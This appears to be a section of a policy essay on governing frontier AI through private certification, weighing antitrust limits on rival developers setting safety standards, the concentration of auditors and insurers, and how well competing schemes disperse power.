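Private certificates would not have protected Anthropic either. Before releasing Fable, the company had several private organisations and the American and British governments attack its safeguards. The tests took thousands of hours in total, but Commerce still acted within three days of the release. Private governance can spread the power to set standards, but it does not remove a government's existing powers.

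### The cartel charge

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, accused a few dominant companies of using fear to gain control over everybody else's rules, and called them "a cartel by any other name". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar accusation to Gomez's in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

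Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the leading companies write them. He compares their plans to how the Securities and Exchange Commission gave the three big American credit rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify. He also cites European car manufacturers, who won an antitrust exemption in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and too important to safety for just anyone to sell and repair.

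A shared test for biological dangers can keep rivals out of a market, even though it doesn't fix prices or limit output as a cartel normally does. Suppose certification costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 25% for one that takes in $200 million. If the small company gave up and its customers brought the large one $300 million in profit, the large company would gain $250 million after paying for its own certification, so it could profit from supporting an expensive standard. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs.

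Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has an interest in the outcome. A standard can also help newcomers, since a hospital that has never heard of a start-up may trust a certificate it recognises. Hassabis would exempt developers whose models fall below the frontier. Gomez's concern about who takes part is better supported, because three leading developers are designing the planned authority and have not settled who else may join or vote.

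### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing automatically, but they usually judge a safety standard by its effects, because common standards often help buyers. Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can abuse standard-setting.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a new version with a time delay. An executive at the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on the subject. He and his colleagues met the chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and helped write a question to the society about time delays. The chairman's reply implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen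 showed it to customers. Hydrolevel eventually failed. The Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme, because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. Before a 1980 vote on whether the association's electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building, steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The steel companies argued that because many governments adopt the code, their campaign was lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Court rejected that defence and explained that private associations may set standards if their procedures stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

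AI developers can probably share test methods and publish a common standard without violating US antitrust law, especially if users, small companies and independent experts also vote on it. Enforcing the standard together is riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies had refused to supply gas for heaters without their association's seal of approval, and the Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. A start-up could make a similar claim if leading developers and cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to anyone without their certificate.

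An agreement to delay new models would be riskier still. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act does not let rivals justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A court would likewise refuse to consider whether developers had good reasons for agreeing to wait 60 days between models.

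A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages. If a body is open and balanced, has an appeals process, and notifies the federal antitrust agencies of its work, it can owe a successful plaintiff only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part. The Justice Department will also say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently passed no antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation, and the White House accord could not create one.

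Such an exemption would make a coordinated slowdown easier, but it could take away the remedy that Hydrolevel used. Congress could limit the harm by exempting, for a fixed period, only agreements that a public agency had approved, and by still letting excluded companies sue over how a standard was written.

### A certificate nobody can do without

A voluntary certificate can become compulsory without a cartel. Once enough insurers and large buyers ask for one, the certifier decides who can do business.

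Insurance could spread such a requirement quickly. Most American property and casualty policies are based on forms from the Insurance Services Office. If the office drafted a clause that covered AI only with one particular certificate, much of the market might adopt it within a few years. Congress partly exempted insurers from antitrust law in 1945, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), states accused insurers of pressing the same office to narrow its standard liability forms, and the Supreme Court let part of the boycott claim continue.

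A developer that loses a private certificate has fewer rights than one that loses a government licence. The Constitution's guarantee of due process binds government but usually not private bodies. Courts sometimes require a powerful private association to follow fair procedures, but they rarely question its standards. In 1970, a federal appeals court let a college accreditor refuse to consider Marjorie Webster Junior College because the college was run for profit.

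A private certifier's refusal seldom restricts a developer as much as a government's refusal of a licence, because the developer could still sell to customers who do not ask for a certificate, or give its model away. This protects developers that a certifier has treated unfairly, but it equally helps those whose models are dangerous. If insurers, buyers and cloud companies all required the certificate, dangerous models would be harder to distribute, but the certificate would work more like a licence.

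### A few auditors and one insurer

Markets in which firms check other firms tend to become concentrated. Eight large accounting firms dominated auditing in the 1980s. After mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, four remained, and they audit nearly all of the largest American companies. In 2006 Congress made it easier for new credit rating agencies to win official status, and several did, but the three established agencies still issue well over 90% of ratings. Buyers prefer a name they know, and a large company needs an auditor with staff in many places.

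Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800.

| Market, with equal shares | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | 5 × 20² | 2,000 |
| Three qualified auditors | 3 × 33.3² | about 3,300 |
| One catastrophe insurer | 100² | 10,000 |

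The auditors would then be more concentrated than the developers they audit. That would also make them hard to discipline. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of seeking a conviction that might have left only three large audit firms. A state that depended on three AI auditors would be similarly reluctant to close one.

Trout's plan for catastrophe cover would probably produce a single insurer, either a mutual owned by the developers or a joint association of insurers. That could be safer, because a monopolist need not win customers by being lenient. But if the law required cover and the only seller was a mutual, the existing developers would help to decide whether a new rival could operate. The price alone could also be an obstacle, since at Trout's expected rates a newcomer with $500 million in revenue would spend 24% to 40% of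 it on $2 billion of cover. Congress could require the mutual to admit any qualified developer and let newcomers appeal refusals to a public official, but that official would then have a say over who builds frontier AI.

### Five tests of power

How much a scheme disperses power depends more on how many bodies can refuse a developer, and what the developer can do after a refusal, than on whether the scheme is public or private.

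| Test | Informal pressure, as in 2026 | Licence under a clear statute | Several competing certifiers | One certifier that everybody requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to exit | Almost none | Leave that country's market | Change certifier, or go without | Sell only to buyers who don't ask |
| Right to appeal | A lawsuit, with few published criteria to cite | Written reasons, then a court | Apply to a rival | The certifier's own procedure, perhaps an antitrust suit |
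| Openness to entrants | Favours companies that officials trust | Depends on thresholds and fees | Good, if certifiers want small clients | Depends on who writes the standard |
| Public accountability | Elections, but secret reasons | Legislators, courts and published decisions | Whatever certifiers publish | Little, unless a law adds it |
| Ease of seizure by government | Government already has control | A president can replace the head | Officials must press each certifier | Officials need to press only one |

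Competing certifiers offer the easiest exit and, if they were truly independent, would offer the best protection against seizure. But a client that can easily leave can also look for a more lenient certifier, as clients have in the credit rating and emissions testing markets. Licensing offers the strongest right of appeal, at least on paper. However, Judge Lin's ruling came about five months after Anthropic's designation, and an appeal that takes that long may restore a company's rights only after it has lost its lead.

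Private schemes are weakest on public accountability. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the White House accord names no public authority to receive reports. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that if private bodies do the daily work of oversight, officials have less reason to learn how AI works, and government becomes less able to judge or replace those bodies. He adds that developers will accept private oversight in return for legal protection only while lawsuits remain frightening and unpredictable. Supporters of a private scheme would therefore have a reason to oppose clearer liability law, even though it would help everyone outside the scheme.

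Governments can also use private bodies to punish people indirectly. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook violations by insurers if they stopped serving gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that such pressure would violate the First Amendment. An official could try the same with an AI developer's insurer, which needs the state's permission to do business. If there were several insurers and auditors under different regulators, the official would have to persuade more people, and it would be more likely that one of them would object in public.
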